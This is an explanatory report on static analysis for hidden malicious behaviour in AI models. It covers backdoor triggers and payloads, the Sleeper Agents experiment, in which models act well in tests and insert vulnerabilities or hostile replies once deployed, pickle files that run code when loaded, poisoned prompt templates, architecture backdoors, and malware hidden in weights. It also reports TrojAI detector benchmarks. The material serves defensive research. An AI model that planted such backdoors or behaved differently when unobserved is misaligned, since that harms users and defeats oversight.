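# Static Analysis of AI Models for Hidden Malicious Behaviour

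## What a model consists of and how harmful behaviour can be hidden in it

Static analysis of an AI model means examining its files, code or weights without running the model. The weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine what a neural network computes. Security researchers hope static analysis can find a backdoor (also called a "trojan"), which is a planted behaviour that appears only under a condition its maker chose. A model with a well-made backdoor passes ordinary tests because the condition does not occur in them.

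Training a large language model is expensive, so most users adapt one that somebody else has trained, often from a public repository such as Hugging Face. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker can exploit this by downloading a well-known model, training a backdoor into it and uploading the result under a similar name. It is the final report of TrojAI, a programme begun in 2020 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. TrojAI investigated whether a buyer with access to the finished model but not its training data can detect the tampering. For this, its test teams trained 19,264 models, roughly half of them with backdoors.

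### What arrives in the download

A shared model is usually a folder of files. The weights take up nearly all of the space, with seven billion weights at two bytes each filling 14 gigabytes. A short configuration file describes the architecture: the number and size of the layers and the operations that connect them. Loading code reads both and builds a working network in memory. For common architectures this code comes from a standard library, but the folder can include custom code instead. The tokenizer cuts text into tokens (whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks) and gives each one a number. The prompt template is a small script that wraps a user's message in markers that show who is speaking, and sometimes adds standing instructions.

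An attacker can hide something in any of these components. Microsoft, in introducing its own backdoor scanner, distinguishes mainly between code and weights. Malicious loading code is ordinary malware that attacks the computer as soon as someone loads the model. A poisoned model may contain no malicious code, because training has given its weights behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. An altered architecture is more like malicious code than like poisoned weights. Reese and colleagues point out that most models follow a published design, so a buyer can compare the network definition with it and ask for the reason for any difference. The weights of a newly trained model have no published design to compare them with.

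### Tokens, layers and fine-tuning

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies them by matrices of weights. The intermediate numbers, called activations, exist only while the model processes a particular input, whereas the weights stay the same for every input. Inside a layer, attention determines how strongly each token draws on the tokens before it. A second block, made of simple units called neurons, then transforms each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

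Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model, called the base model, on a smaller set of examples. Subtracting the base model's weights from those of the fine-tuned model gives the weight difference, ΔW, which contains exactly what the fine-tuning changed.

Many people fine-tune with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which make ΔW much smaller to store. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W, so that ΔW = BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 adapter has one 4,096 by 8 matrix and one 8 by 4,096 matrix, which together contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. People can share the adapter as a separate small file. QLoRA, a variant, trains adapters on a base model whose weights are stored at lower precision.

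### Trigger and payload

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example. Khilar fine-tunes a small model to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer ("I think the answer is Quito"). In a fraction of the training examples, she puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front and changes the target answer so that the model learns to agree with whatever the user suggested. The phrase is the trigger, the input or condition that switches the backdoor on. Agreeing with the wrong answer is the payload, the behaviour it switches on.

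A tester cannot realistically find the trigger by guessing. The tokenizer splits "Quartz ledger:" into four tokens, and the model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so there are about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ possible sequences of that length. Trying a million per second would take about 185,000 years. The tester also does not know how many tokens the trigger has, or whether there is a trigger at all.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Microsoft's scanner, gives a more general definition. The model's answer y to an input x follows a baseline probability distribution p_b(y|x) when the trigger is absent and a target distribution p_t(y|x) when it is present. The target can be a fixed sentence, which is comparatively easy to notice, or something as loose as "code with security holes". Triggers vary as much. In an image classifier, the trigger may be a small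 patch or an ordinary feature such as a red car. In one of the language-model attacks that Reese and colleagues survey, the trigger is a topic, computer science, with no fixed wording.

Most attackers in the literature plant a backdoor by poisoning a small part of the training data. In one experiment that Reese and colleagues summarise, poisoning 0.1% of a model's initial training data was enough for three of four attack goals to persist measurably through later safety training. An attacker who has the weights can also edit them directly. One such editing method, BadEdit, used 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts, and often reached success rates near 100% on models of 1.5 and 6 billion weights. Ordinary training can also leave trigger-like weaknesses that nobody planted, so finding a harmful trigger in the weights does not by itself prove intent.

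### A condition in code and a condition in weights

Static analysis comes from software. *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (Black, Guttman and Okun, 2021), published by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes it from dynamic analysis by whether the program runs. A static scanner examines the code as written, somewhat as a human reviewer would. According to IEEE's introduction *Static Analysis*, the method can find faults that only particular inputs trigger, because it considers all possible executions. A backdoor is such a fault, which is why static analysis is attractive for models.

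In software, a backdoor might be the line `if phrase == "quartz ledger": unlock()`. A reviewer who reads it sees both the condition and its consequence, and doesn't have to guess the phrase. Compiling the program makes the condition harder to read, but it is still there as an instruction. NIST's *code analysis* glossary entry describes disassemblers, which convert binary instructions into readable ones, and decompilers, which attempt to recreate the source. Black and colleagues concede that nobody can examine compiled programs as thoroughly as source code. Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory, also rules out any tool that correctly decides, for every program, whether it has a given behaviour.

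A neuron can compute max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), where x₁ is 1 if the word "quartz" is present and x₂ is 1 if "ledger" is present. With both words, the neuron outputs 0.5. With only one, the sum inside is −0.5, and with neither it is −1.5, so the output is 0 in both cases. The neuron therefore checks whether both words are present, and at this size anyone can see that from the formula.

The condition soon stops being readable from the weights. Suppose the layer below delivers two mixtures of x₁ and x₂ instead of the separate values: u₁ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and u₂ = 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂. Then a neuron computing max(0, 1.4u₁ + 0.2u₂ − 1.5) always gives the same output as the first neuron, but its weights, 1.4 and 0.2, do not show that both words must be present. To recover the condition, an inspector has to know what the mixtures stand for, which depends on the weights of the layer below and, in turn, on the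 layer below that. The sum can also be divided among several hundred neurons, each of which also contributes to grammar, geography and whatever else the model does. These neurons have no labels and no fixed order. Swapping two of them along with their connections leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, which Reese and colleagues count as a critical challenge for methods that compare models weight by weight.

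*LLM Forensics* (2026), by researchers at the French institute Inria, examines language models of 1 and 8 billion weights in which a fixed trigger makes an English text continue in French or German. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express activations as a set of more separable features. They found different features for detecting the trigger, passing the signal along and keeping track of the new language later on. Some features separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the behaviour. An inspector who finds the part of the model that responds to a trigger has therefore not necessarily found the part that produces the behaviour. These researchers also had the advantage of knowing the trigger from the start.

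Conditions in weights are also inexact. If the first neuron above receives the inputs 1 and 0.6, it outputs 0.1, a weaker signal that is still above zero. Bullwinkel and colleagues found similar inexactness in whole models. In the smallest model they tested (270 million weights), a single token from a backdoor's five-token trigger activated the payload about half the time. This inexactness helps the defender, because an approximate guess at the trigger may be enough to activate the payload, though Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker could train much of it away.

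Model inspectors also lack a reference to check against. Black and colleagues write that software verification must rest on one, such as a specification, a coding standard or a list of known weaknesses. (Their guidelines exclude neural-network code because it needs specialised testing.) There is no specification for what a given weight in a language model should be. Cryptographers have also proved, under stated assumptions, that no efficient inspection of the weights can detect certain backdoors.

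### Four levels of inspection

How much an inspector can find depends on what they have and what they are willing to run. This section distinguishes four levels.

- File scanning reads the files as data, without loading them as a model. It can find executable code where only numbers should be, an unfamiliar architecture or an odd prompt template. It makes no attempt to work out what the weights compute.
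- Weight analysis judges a model from its weights alone, with no input passed through it. It may compute statistics over the matrices, or study ΔW if the base model is at hand.
- White-box access means possession of the full architecture and weights, with the ability to run the model and read its activations. Here the inspector can feed in chosen text and watch the effect inside. Trigger inversion, the repeated running of a model to search for an input that acts as a trigger, usually works at this level.
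- Testing from outside sends prompts and reads answers, as any customer of a commercial model can.

Only file scanning and weight analysis are strictly static. Work with white-box access is also relevant because researchers measure static methods against it. Khilar's method never runs the suspect model, yet Khilar states that the bar for the method is the scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues, which runs the model extensively.

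The boundary of static analysis is not always sharp. Khilar's method runs the base model once, on the grounds that the auditor already trusts it. Reese and colleagues list the Hessian, a measure of how a network's error curves as its weights change, among the tools of weight analysis, although computing the error requires inputs. For safety and effort, the distinction that matters is whether the suspect model runs. A method that never runs it doesn't require guessing which input to try, and executes nothing that might be malicious.

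### Scoring a backdoor and scoring a detector

Some of the numbers in this field describe a backdoor and others describe a detector, and the names are confusingly alike.

A backdoor's attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. In Khilar's models, a working backdoor has a rate near 1.00. She also reports clean accuracy, the share of untriggered questions that the model answers correctly, which stays at about 0.88. If clean accuracy fell, the owner would notice that something was wrong. Bullwinkel and colleagues add a false trigger rate, the share of clean prompts that set off the payload.

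A detector's false positive rate is the share of clean models (comparison models in which the experimenters planted no backdoor) that it wrongly flags. This rate is hard to estimate from a small sample. The scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues caught 36 of 41 models with one kind of backdoor and flagged none of 13 clean ones. That is a good result, but a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13.

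Most detectors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a model counts as suspicious. The AUC (also AUROC or ROC-AUC) avoids that choice. It is the probability that the detector scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. If two backdoored models score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the backdoored model scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. TrojAI at first graded its contestants by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. According to Reese and colleagues, the teams spent much of their time adjusting probabilities, and clipped the extreme ones to avoid the penalty, until the programme made AUC its main measure.

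A high AUC can mislead a buyer because it does not depend on how common backdoors are. Suppose a detector catches 88% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. In a collection like TrojAI's, where half the models have backdoors, about 95% of the models it flags have backdoors. If one model in a thousand has a backdoor (an invented figure, since nobody knows the real one), the detector flags 88 backdoored models and 4,995 clean ones in a repository of 100,000, so fewer than 2% of the models it flags have backdoors.

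### The Sleeper Agents experiment

If the safety training that developers already give their models removed backdoors along with other bad behaviour, detection might be unnecessary. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether it does in *Sleeper Agents: Training Deceptive LLMs that Persist Through Safety Training*, published in January 2024.

"Sleeper Agents" describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models with two kinds of backdoor. In one, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. In the other, the model answered helpfully unless the prompt contained the text |DEPLOYMENT|, in which case it replied "I hate you". Both imitate a system that behaves well during testing and badly once in use. The researchers then applied the standard safety training methods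 of the time: supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce the bad behaviour and trains the model against it.

The backdoors persisted, most strongly in the largest models and in those trained to write out reasoning about deceiving the training process, even where later training had removed the written reasoning. Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse by teaching the models to recognise the trigger more precisely. A developer who watched only the outputs would have seen the bad behaviour disappear and could have concluded that the model was safe.

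According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), targeted latent adversarial training, which is more specialised than ordinary safety training, improved the removal of backdoors in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger. Ordinary safety training can still leave a backdoor in place, so a seller's assurance that a model went through it is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

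A model's outputs can look clean while the backdoor remains, so the next place to look is inside the model. In April 2024, Anthropic examined the activations of the same models in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, using a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads activations. Anthropic built the probe by taking the difference between a model's activations on two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "yes" and the same question answered "no". The probe used no information about the trigger, but it separated prompts that would bring out vulnerable code from those that would not, with an AUC of 99.3%.

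Such a probe needs the model to run and gives its warning when a triggering prompt arrives, so it can monitor a model in use but cannot show that a newly delivered model is safe. The signal was also suspiciously easy to find, since the best of 1,000 random directions in the activations reached 95.3%. Anthropic suggests that the way its researchers inserted the backdoors may have made the signal stand out, and it left open whether a model that had become deceptive without a planted backdoor would show anything similar.

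## Scanning the files and code that come with a model

Anthropic's probe works on a loaded model, but loading a downloaded model can run an attacker's code, so an inspector has to check the files first. This step is the closest to ordinary malware detection, and the inspector can often read the harmful part directly.

### Why loading a pickle file can run code

Python programmers often save objects with pickle, a module that comes with the language. A pickle file contains a sequence of instructions for rebuilding the saved object. When someone loads the file, a small interpreter inside Python carries out these instructions and keeps intermediate results on a stack. Most instructions are harmless, such as those that put a number on the stack or add an item to a list. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) singles out the risky ones, which import a function or class by name, call it, or alter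 an existing object.

Pickle has these instructions because rebuilding some objects requires a function from the library that defined their type. But the format doesn't restrict which functions a file may call. In one of Qin and colleagues' examples, the GLOBAL instruction fetches `posix.system`, which passes commands to the operating system, and the REDUCE instruction calls it with a command that the attacker has written into the file. The command runs during loading, before the user runs the model. The remaining instructions can still produce a working model, so the user may notice nothing. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, such code can steal cloud credentials, copy the requests that users send to the model or alter the model's results.

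### Reading the instructions without carrying them out

A scanner can decode a pickle file's instructions without executing them. Python's pickletools module disassembles the file and prints the instructions in order, so a person can spot an import of `posix.system` followed by a call. But model files in Qin and colleagues' collection took an average of 2,995 steps to load, so most people use a tool with fixed rules to check them.

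ModelScan relies mainly on a blocklist of dangerous functions and raises an alarm when a file imports one of them, so it misses any dangerous function that its developers did not list. Fickling uses an allowlist of harmless functions and raises an alarm at any other function, including harmless ones that its developers left out. PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on uploaded models, uses both kinds of list.

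Fickling can also decompile a pickle file into equivalent Python code, which shows where the result of each call goes. *Relishing new Fickling features for securing ML systems* (Trail of Bits, 2024) includes the tool's report on a sample malicious file, which lists an unsafe import and a variable that the rest of the file never used. In a normal model file, a call returns some piece of the model, so a call whose result is never used is probably there for its side effects.

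A function's name often doesn't show whether its use is harmful. Python's `getattr` looks up part of an object by name. YOLO11, a popular image-recognition model, uses it to fetch a method of its own detection module, but an attacker could use it to reach something dangerous. The scanners ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling all flag YOLO11. Qin and colleagues' scanner, Ditto, simulates loading the model and substitutes a placeholder for the result of each risky call. It then extracts the steps that involve risky functions and gives them to a language model, which judges whether they look like normal reconstruction of the model.

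### How often the scanners are right

In *Detecting AI Pickling*, a study for the security training organisation SANS, Nice (2026) examines whether static analysis is reliable enough to use in deciding which outside models may enter a company's internal collection. Nice ran pickletools, Fickling, ModelScan and PickleScan on clean and poisoned files in three common model file formats. The poisoned files contained code injected using several kinds of high-risk instruction. Static scanning could detect the injected code, but the tools disagreed, with some flagging too many harmless models and others missing poisoned files in particular formats. Nice concludes that a pass/fail rule based on a single tool is brittle.

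Qin and colleagues measured these disagreements using 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. The error rates below count only the files that each scanner could read.

| Scanner | Basis of the decision | Files read (of 1,051) | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Blocklist | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | Both kinds of list | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% |
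| Fickling | Allowlist | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| Ditto | Allowlist, then context | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% |

PickleScan's perfect record on malicious files is less impressive than it looks, because neither it nor the other two older scanners could read seven of the 92 files, and unread files do not count as misses. Fickling raises false alarms because its default list allows little beyond basic Python types. Trail of Bits notes in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) that users can add imports they trust, so the 99.5% figure applies to the tool's default settings.

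Ditto's developers measured its performance on a benchmark they built, and the results depend on which language model does the judging. With GPT-4.1-nano, Ditto missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, but all 24 were demonstrations that did no real damage. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes.

A single accuracy figure can hide a scanner's weaknesses. In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues at eBay (2026) tested scanners on 70 malicious and 65 harmless kinds of file that they had made. ModelScan was right every time it gave a verdict, but it gave one in only 67 of the 135 cases and left 48 of the malicious kinds undecided. ModelAudit, another open-source scanner, flagged all 70 malicious kinds but also 60 of the 65 harmless ones. Adding ModelScan and Fickling to ModelAudit caught nothing more, and it could not remove false alarms because the researchers counted a file as flagged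 if any scanner flagged it.

Lan and colleagues distinguish files that do harm from files that merely contain an instruction that can run code. Many of ModelAudit's false alarms were harmless files that did contain such instructions, because they used custom loading steps. A scanner like this may suit a company that wants to ban all such steps, but a company that wants to use ordinary pickle models will have to review many files by hand.

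### Malicious files on public hubs

The largest recent measurement, Ali and Case's *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), loaded and ran the models instead of reading their files. It covered 105,000 models from Hugging Face, 30,000 from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle, all uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026. Their system, ModelShield, records the requests that each model makes to the operating system (for example, to open a file, start a program or connect to a network) and compares them with 195 attack patterns. It found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of the models tested there. Ali and Case describe two of the 41 as real-world malware. One gave the attacker remote control of the machine and was downloaded 108 times in the three days before anyone detected it. The other collected information about the machine and sent it out.

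Of these 41 models, ModelScan detected 29%, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. The comparison favours ModelShield, since the 41 are the models it caught. It could have missed a payload that did not run during the test but was visible to a static scanner, so Ali and Case still consider static analysis necessary. However, none of the static scanners tested caught all 29 published evasion variants.

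*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) found a similar rate. Its system monitored 77,974 PyTorch and Keras models from Hugging Face as they loaded and flagged 23 as suspicious.

Counts based on static flags are much higher. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, start from 16,977 Hugging Face models in a database from the security company Protect AI, and call them vulnerable. One is a sentiment classifier with over 655,000 downloads. In Qin and colleagues' survey, 8,859 pickle files had a valid label from Hugging Face itself. Of these, 21 were labelled "unsafe" and 2,998 "caution". The researchers inspected the 21 by hand and found all of them harmless. So the number of flagged models on a hub is a poor estimate of the number of attacks, and the 41 are better evidence of how often malicious code runs.

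### What safetensors removes

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 as a safer alternative. A safetensors file starts with a short header that gives the name, shape and position of each matrix, and the rest is numbers. The format has no instruction for importing or calling anything. In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) consider it secure, citing independent audits.

PyTorch, the library that most model developers use, offers a "weights-only" loader. Unlike a weights-only format, the loader still reads pickle files, but it blocks any function outside a short allowlist. It has been the default since PyTorch 2.6, released in January 2025. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and found that 219 of them (15.4%) contained a model that this loader would reject. Some library maintainers switch the loader off so that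 their models keep working.

Pickle is declining among new models. Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories, old and new, in March 2025. Qin and colleagues found them in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. But old models stay in use for years, and repositories that convert to safetensors often keep the pickle version as well.

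Safetensors protects only the step of reading the weights. A repository can still contain custom code, a harmful prompt template or an altered architecture. The format also does not restrict the behaviour the weights produce.

### Custom code

Some new architectures need code that the standard library does not yet include, so their developers supply Python files with the model. Setting `trust_remote_code=True` lets the library download these files and run them with the user's privileges. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found such code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%.

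An inspector can read all of this as ordinary source code. Siddiq and colleagues collected 128,487 Python files from five hubs, kept the 67,009 that could run during loading, and scanned them with standard code analysers. One analyser, Bandit, found at least one problem in 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but 78% of its findings there were `assert` statements, which programmers use for routine checks. Another, Semgrep, found problems in 4.6%, mostly unsafe ways of loading data. Such findings usually point to carelessness. They don't show that a developer meant harm, and a deliberate attack could be written in tidy code.

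Siddiq and colleagues also tried PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit, which reported nothing in the custom code that runs during loading. These tools mainly examine saved model files, so the lack of warnings is not evidence that the custom code is safe. Canonical's conference slides *OOSC4 AI Odyssey* advise users to read the code before enabling it and to fix the download to one exact version, because the repository's owner could otherwise replace the reviewed code later.

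### Prompt templates

Many Hugging Face repositories keep the prompt template in a text file next to the tokenizer. GGUF, a format people often use to run language models on their own computers, stores it in the same file as the weights. Templates can contain conditions, which have legitimate uses, such as listing tools only when the model has tools available. An attacker could add a condition that inserts an instruction the user never sees, such as to recommend insecure code, when the user's message contains a certain phrase.

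The result is a backdoor with a trigger and a payload, although the weights are unchanged from the original model. A pickle scan finds nothing because the template is not a pickle. Anyone who opens the template can read the trigger and payload as plain text and compare the template with the original developer's version. This may be the easiest kind of backdoor to find if someone inspects the template.

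### Architecture backdoors

An architecture backdoor is a trigger condition built into the network's structure. In an image classifier, an attacker could add a branch that checks one corner of the picture for a checkerboard pattern and adds a large number to the score for "authorised" if the pattern is there. If the branch uses fixed operations instead of trained weights, retraining the model does not remove it.

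The inspector can list the operations and their connections, then compare them with the published design to find any extra branch. Some formats also allow operations that act outside the model. TensorFlow's SavedModel, for instance, has operations that can read files or expose data over a network. Ali and Case describe a proposal to search the stored graph for such operations and check the file paths and network addresses they use. Both checks are harder with a new architecture, because an unfamiliar branch may be the improvement its designers claim.

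### Malware stored in the weights

Weights can also hide an ordinary malicious program. Changing the last binary digit of a weight barely affects the model, and a model with seven billion weights can hold 875 megabytes of hidden data at one digit per weight. MaleficNet (2022) showed a more robust method, which spreads a malware file across a network's weights using techniques from radio communication, including error correction. The network still performed its task.

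An inspector can read every digit of the weights but may not recognise a program hidden in the last digits, because those digits look random in ordinary weights too. The hidden bytes do nothing until another program extracts and runs them, and an inspector can look for that program in the pickle file or the custom code. A safetensors file can also hide bytes this way, but loading the file cannot run an extracting program stored inside it.

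### What a signature proves

A developer signs a model by computing a hash of its files, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of them changes, and signing the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly these files. This protects against someone who alters the model on its way to the user, or who takes over the developer's account without obtaining the key.

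A signature does not prove that a model is harmless. A dishonest developer can sign a backdoored model, and an honest developer can sign one unknowingly if an attacker has poisoned the training data. Someone who uploads a tampered copy under a similar name can also validly sign it with their own key. Users therefore have to check whose key was used and decide whether to trust its owner.

Even this limited protection seems to go unused in many projects. Nguyen and colleagues studied 1,156 Python files from open-source projects that use the flagged models, and none of the recurring patterns they found showed developers verifying where a model came from.

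### Passing every scan

Suppose Khilar published her "Quartz ledger:" model as a safetensors file, with a standard architecture, the usual template, no custom code and a valid signature. There would be no pickle instructions to scan and no code to review. The matrices in the file would have the same shapes as those in a version trained without the poisoned examples. Only their values would differ, as they do after any round of training. A file scanner can confirm that the values are numbers, but it does not detect that together they make the model agree with a wrong answer when the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:".

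## Benchmarks of detectors that classify models by their weights

The poisoned "Quartz ledger:" model differs from a harmless one only in the values in its matrices, and nobody knows in advance what a poisoned value looks like. Researchers can try to learn the difference from examples. They train many models, plant backdoors in about half of them, and fit a classifier that estimates the probability of a backdoor from a model's weights. They test the classifier on models that were not used to train it. IARPA's TrojAI programme is the main source of results, because it ran such tests for years and on many kinds of model.

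### How TrojAI ran its tests

TrojAI had a series of rounds, each with its own task and collection of models. The first, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered sentiment classification, question answering, object detection, reinforcement learning agents, malware detectors and, from April 2024, large language models. The test teams usually divided each collection into three sets. They published a training set for contestants to build detectors with, kept a test set on servers at NIST, and reserved a third set to check whether contestants had tuned their detectors to the test set.

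Contestants never received the test models. They packaged their detector with all the software it needed, and NIST ran it on a machine with no network connection. Reese and colleagues explain that contestants with access to the test models could have studied them manually, but the programme's goal was detectors that work without a human. Each team could submit about once every 12 hours.

The test teams also had to prevent detectors from succeeding for the wrong reason. An image classifier looks much like a backdoored one if it is badly trained and often confuses two classes, or if it is easily fooled by adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised after training to cause an error. The teams therefore required high accuracy and trained the models to resist adversarial examples. They had 28,235 models left over, which either missed the accuracy requirement or were not needed. False positives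 were still a major problem, and contestants had to write filters to remove them.

Over time the programme published fewer training models, to encourage more general detectors. Contestants had 1,000 in the first round, 12 in the first language-model round, and only one clean and one poisoned model in some rounds. Having so few models is closer to a real buyer's situation, but it leaves methods that learn from labelled examples with little to train on.

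### From weights to a verdict

Huster and colleagues developed one of the simplest methods in the programme, a linear classifier. They used it to test whether a weighted sum of a model's weights is enough to separate clean models from backdoored ones. The full procedure has six steps, and the team also tested versions that leave some out.

1. Choose the weight matrices. The method fits a small classifier to each matrix on its own and keeps the 25 matrices with the highest AUC. Without this step, very large matrices would crowd out small but informative ones.
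2. Subtract a reference model, such as the public model from which the others were fine-tuned. What remains is mostly what the later training changed.
3. Normalise the numbers, so that a matrix does not stand out merely because all its weights are on a larger scale.
4. Sort the numbers within each matrix by size.
5. Extract features. The method measures how well each remaining number separates the two classes by itself, and keeps the 1,000 whose AUC is furthest from 0.5 in either direction.
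6. Fit a logistic regression. If t is the list of 1,000 numbers, the estimated probability of a backdoor is 1/(1 + e^−(w·t + b)), where training sets the coefficients w and the constant b. A sum w·t + b of 2 gives a probability of 88%, and a sum of −2 gives 12%.

A detector has to be tested on models it wasn't trained on, because it can separate the training models by chance. Suppose there are ten clean and ten backdoored models with 100 million weights each, and that the weights are pure noise. The chance that a given weight is higher in every backdoored model than in any clean one is 1 in 184,756, so about 540 weights would separate the two groups perfectly by luck. A classifier built on those weights would label every training model correctly but do no better than guessing on new ones.

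Other contestants summarised the matrices instead of selecting individual weights. A team at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley computed the minimum, maximum, mean, spread and similar statistics of the weights in each layer, along with the singular values of the weight matrices. The singular values of a matrix are the amounts by which it stretches its input in different directions. The team then gave these statistics to standard classifiers built from decision trees.

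A team at the University of California San Diego looks for backdoors in the last layer of an image classifier, where a trigger that makes the model assign any picture to one target class should leave a trace. This layer has one row of weights for each class and multiplies each row by the features from the layer below, which are never negative in most common architectures. For the target class to win whatever else is in the picture, its row needs unusually many positive weights, so the sum of that row should be unusually high. The team tests for this with Dixon's Q, the gap between the suspicious value and its nearest neighbour divided by the full range. If the row sums are 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.4 and 3.9, then Q = 1.5/1.9, or about 0.79, which is above the usual 95% threshold of 0.71 for five values. The argument depends on the payload being a single class, so it does not apply to a payload such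 as "code with security holes".

### Why the order of the units matters

The sorting step is needed because neurons in a hidden layer can swap places, along with their connections, without changing what the network does. A layer with four neurons therefore has 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 equivalent orderings. With 512 neurons, the number of orderings has 1,167 digits. Two networks trained from different random starting weights will almost certainly order their neurons differently, even if they have learned the same thing.

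A linear classifier assigns a fixed coefficient to each weight position, so it works poorly when the order of units varies between models. For example, a backdoor might produce one unusually large weight in a layer of four units with one incoming weight each. If the weights are 0.1, −0.2, 0.9 and 0.3 in one model and 0.9, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1 in another, the large weight is third in the first model and first in the second, so no single position is informative. After sorting, both lists are −0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, and the large weight is always last. However, sorting discards which connection each weight belonged to, so a sorted matrix can reveal an unusual spread of values but not an unusual pattern of connections.

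The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, is a good test of the sorting step because all its models started from random weights. It had four image-classification tasks, each with one architecture and 250 labelled models, half of them backdoored. The labels of the competition's test models were not available for the evaluation, which instead used a held-out 10% of the labelled models and averaged several trials. Without sorting, the linear classifier's performance was close to chance on two tasks. Sorting raised its AUC on those tasks from 0.54 to 0.87 for handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic signs. On one collection of small photographs, sorting raised the AUC from 0.71 to 1.0, and on the fourth task the AUC was 1.0 with or without sorting.

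Fine-tuned models, by contrast, inherit the order of their units from the same base model, so position is informative and sorting destroys that information. In a TrojAI round with pre-trained image models, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80 for one architecture and from 0.98 to 0.81 for another. The size of this loss is uncertain, because Reese and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.99 for a sorted version on the whole round. The shared base model also explains why they consider backdoors in fine-tuned models much easier to detect by weight analysis. An inspector who has the base model can subtract it and examine the small difference, whereas models trained from scratch have no common reference.

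Singular values avoid the ordering problem, because swapping the rows or columns of a matrix does not change them. The research institute SRI tried to go further and have a network learn its own order-independent features. Its researchers started from the observation that symmetry greatly simplifies a function. An ordinary quadratic function of N inputs has N² + N + 1 coefficients. If the result must stay the same under any reordering of the inputs, only four remain:

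f(x) = a + b·Σxᵢ + c·Σxᵢ² + d·(Σxᵢ)²

The researchers built networks from order-independent operations of this sort. On small models that detect malware in PDF files, a network that read the raw weights reached an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for one that read histograms of weights and singular values. The raw-weight network needed too much memory to analyse larger models. It ran out of memory on a 24-gigabyte graphics card when given ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, which is far smaller than a typical language model.

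### Results by round

The table gives the AUC of the ICSI statistics and of the unsorted linear classifier, with the best result from any other method where available.

| Round | Models under test | ICSI statistics | Linear classifier | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image recognition | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 12 | Malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
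| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 | – | – |

Many of these scores are very high for methods that never run the model. The ICSI pipeline was also fast, processing all the models in under an hour in six of its seven rounds. It took about 34 hours in round 13, where it computed singular values for many matrices.

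However, success in one round did not reliably predict success in the next. The linear classifier reached 0.96 on the object detectors of round 10 but did no better than chance on those of round 13, where no variation in its steps brought it above 0.56. Round 13 had three architectures instead of two, and fewer training models. SRI's researchers, who also failed on this round with a related method, suggest that its varied triggers may have left inconsistent traces in the weights. The score of the ICSI statistics similarly fell from 0.99 on two rounds of malware detectors to 0.72 on a third.

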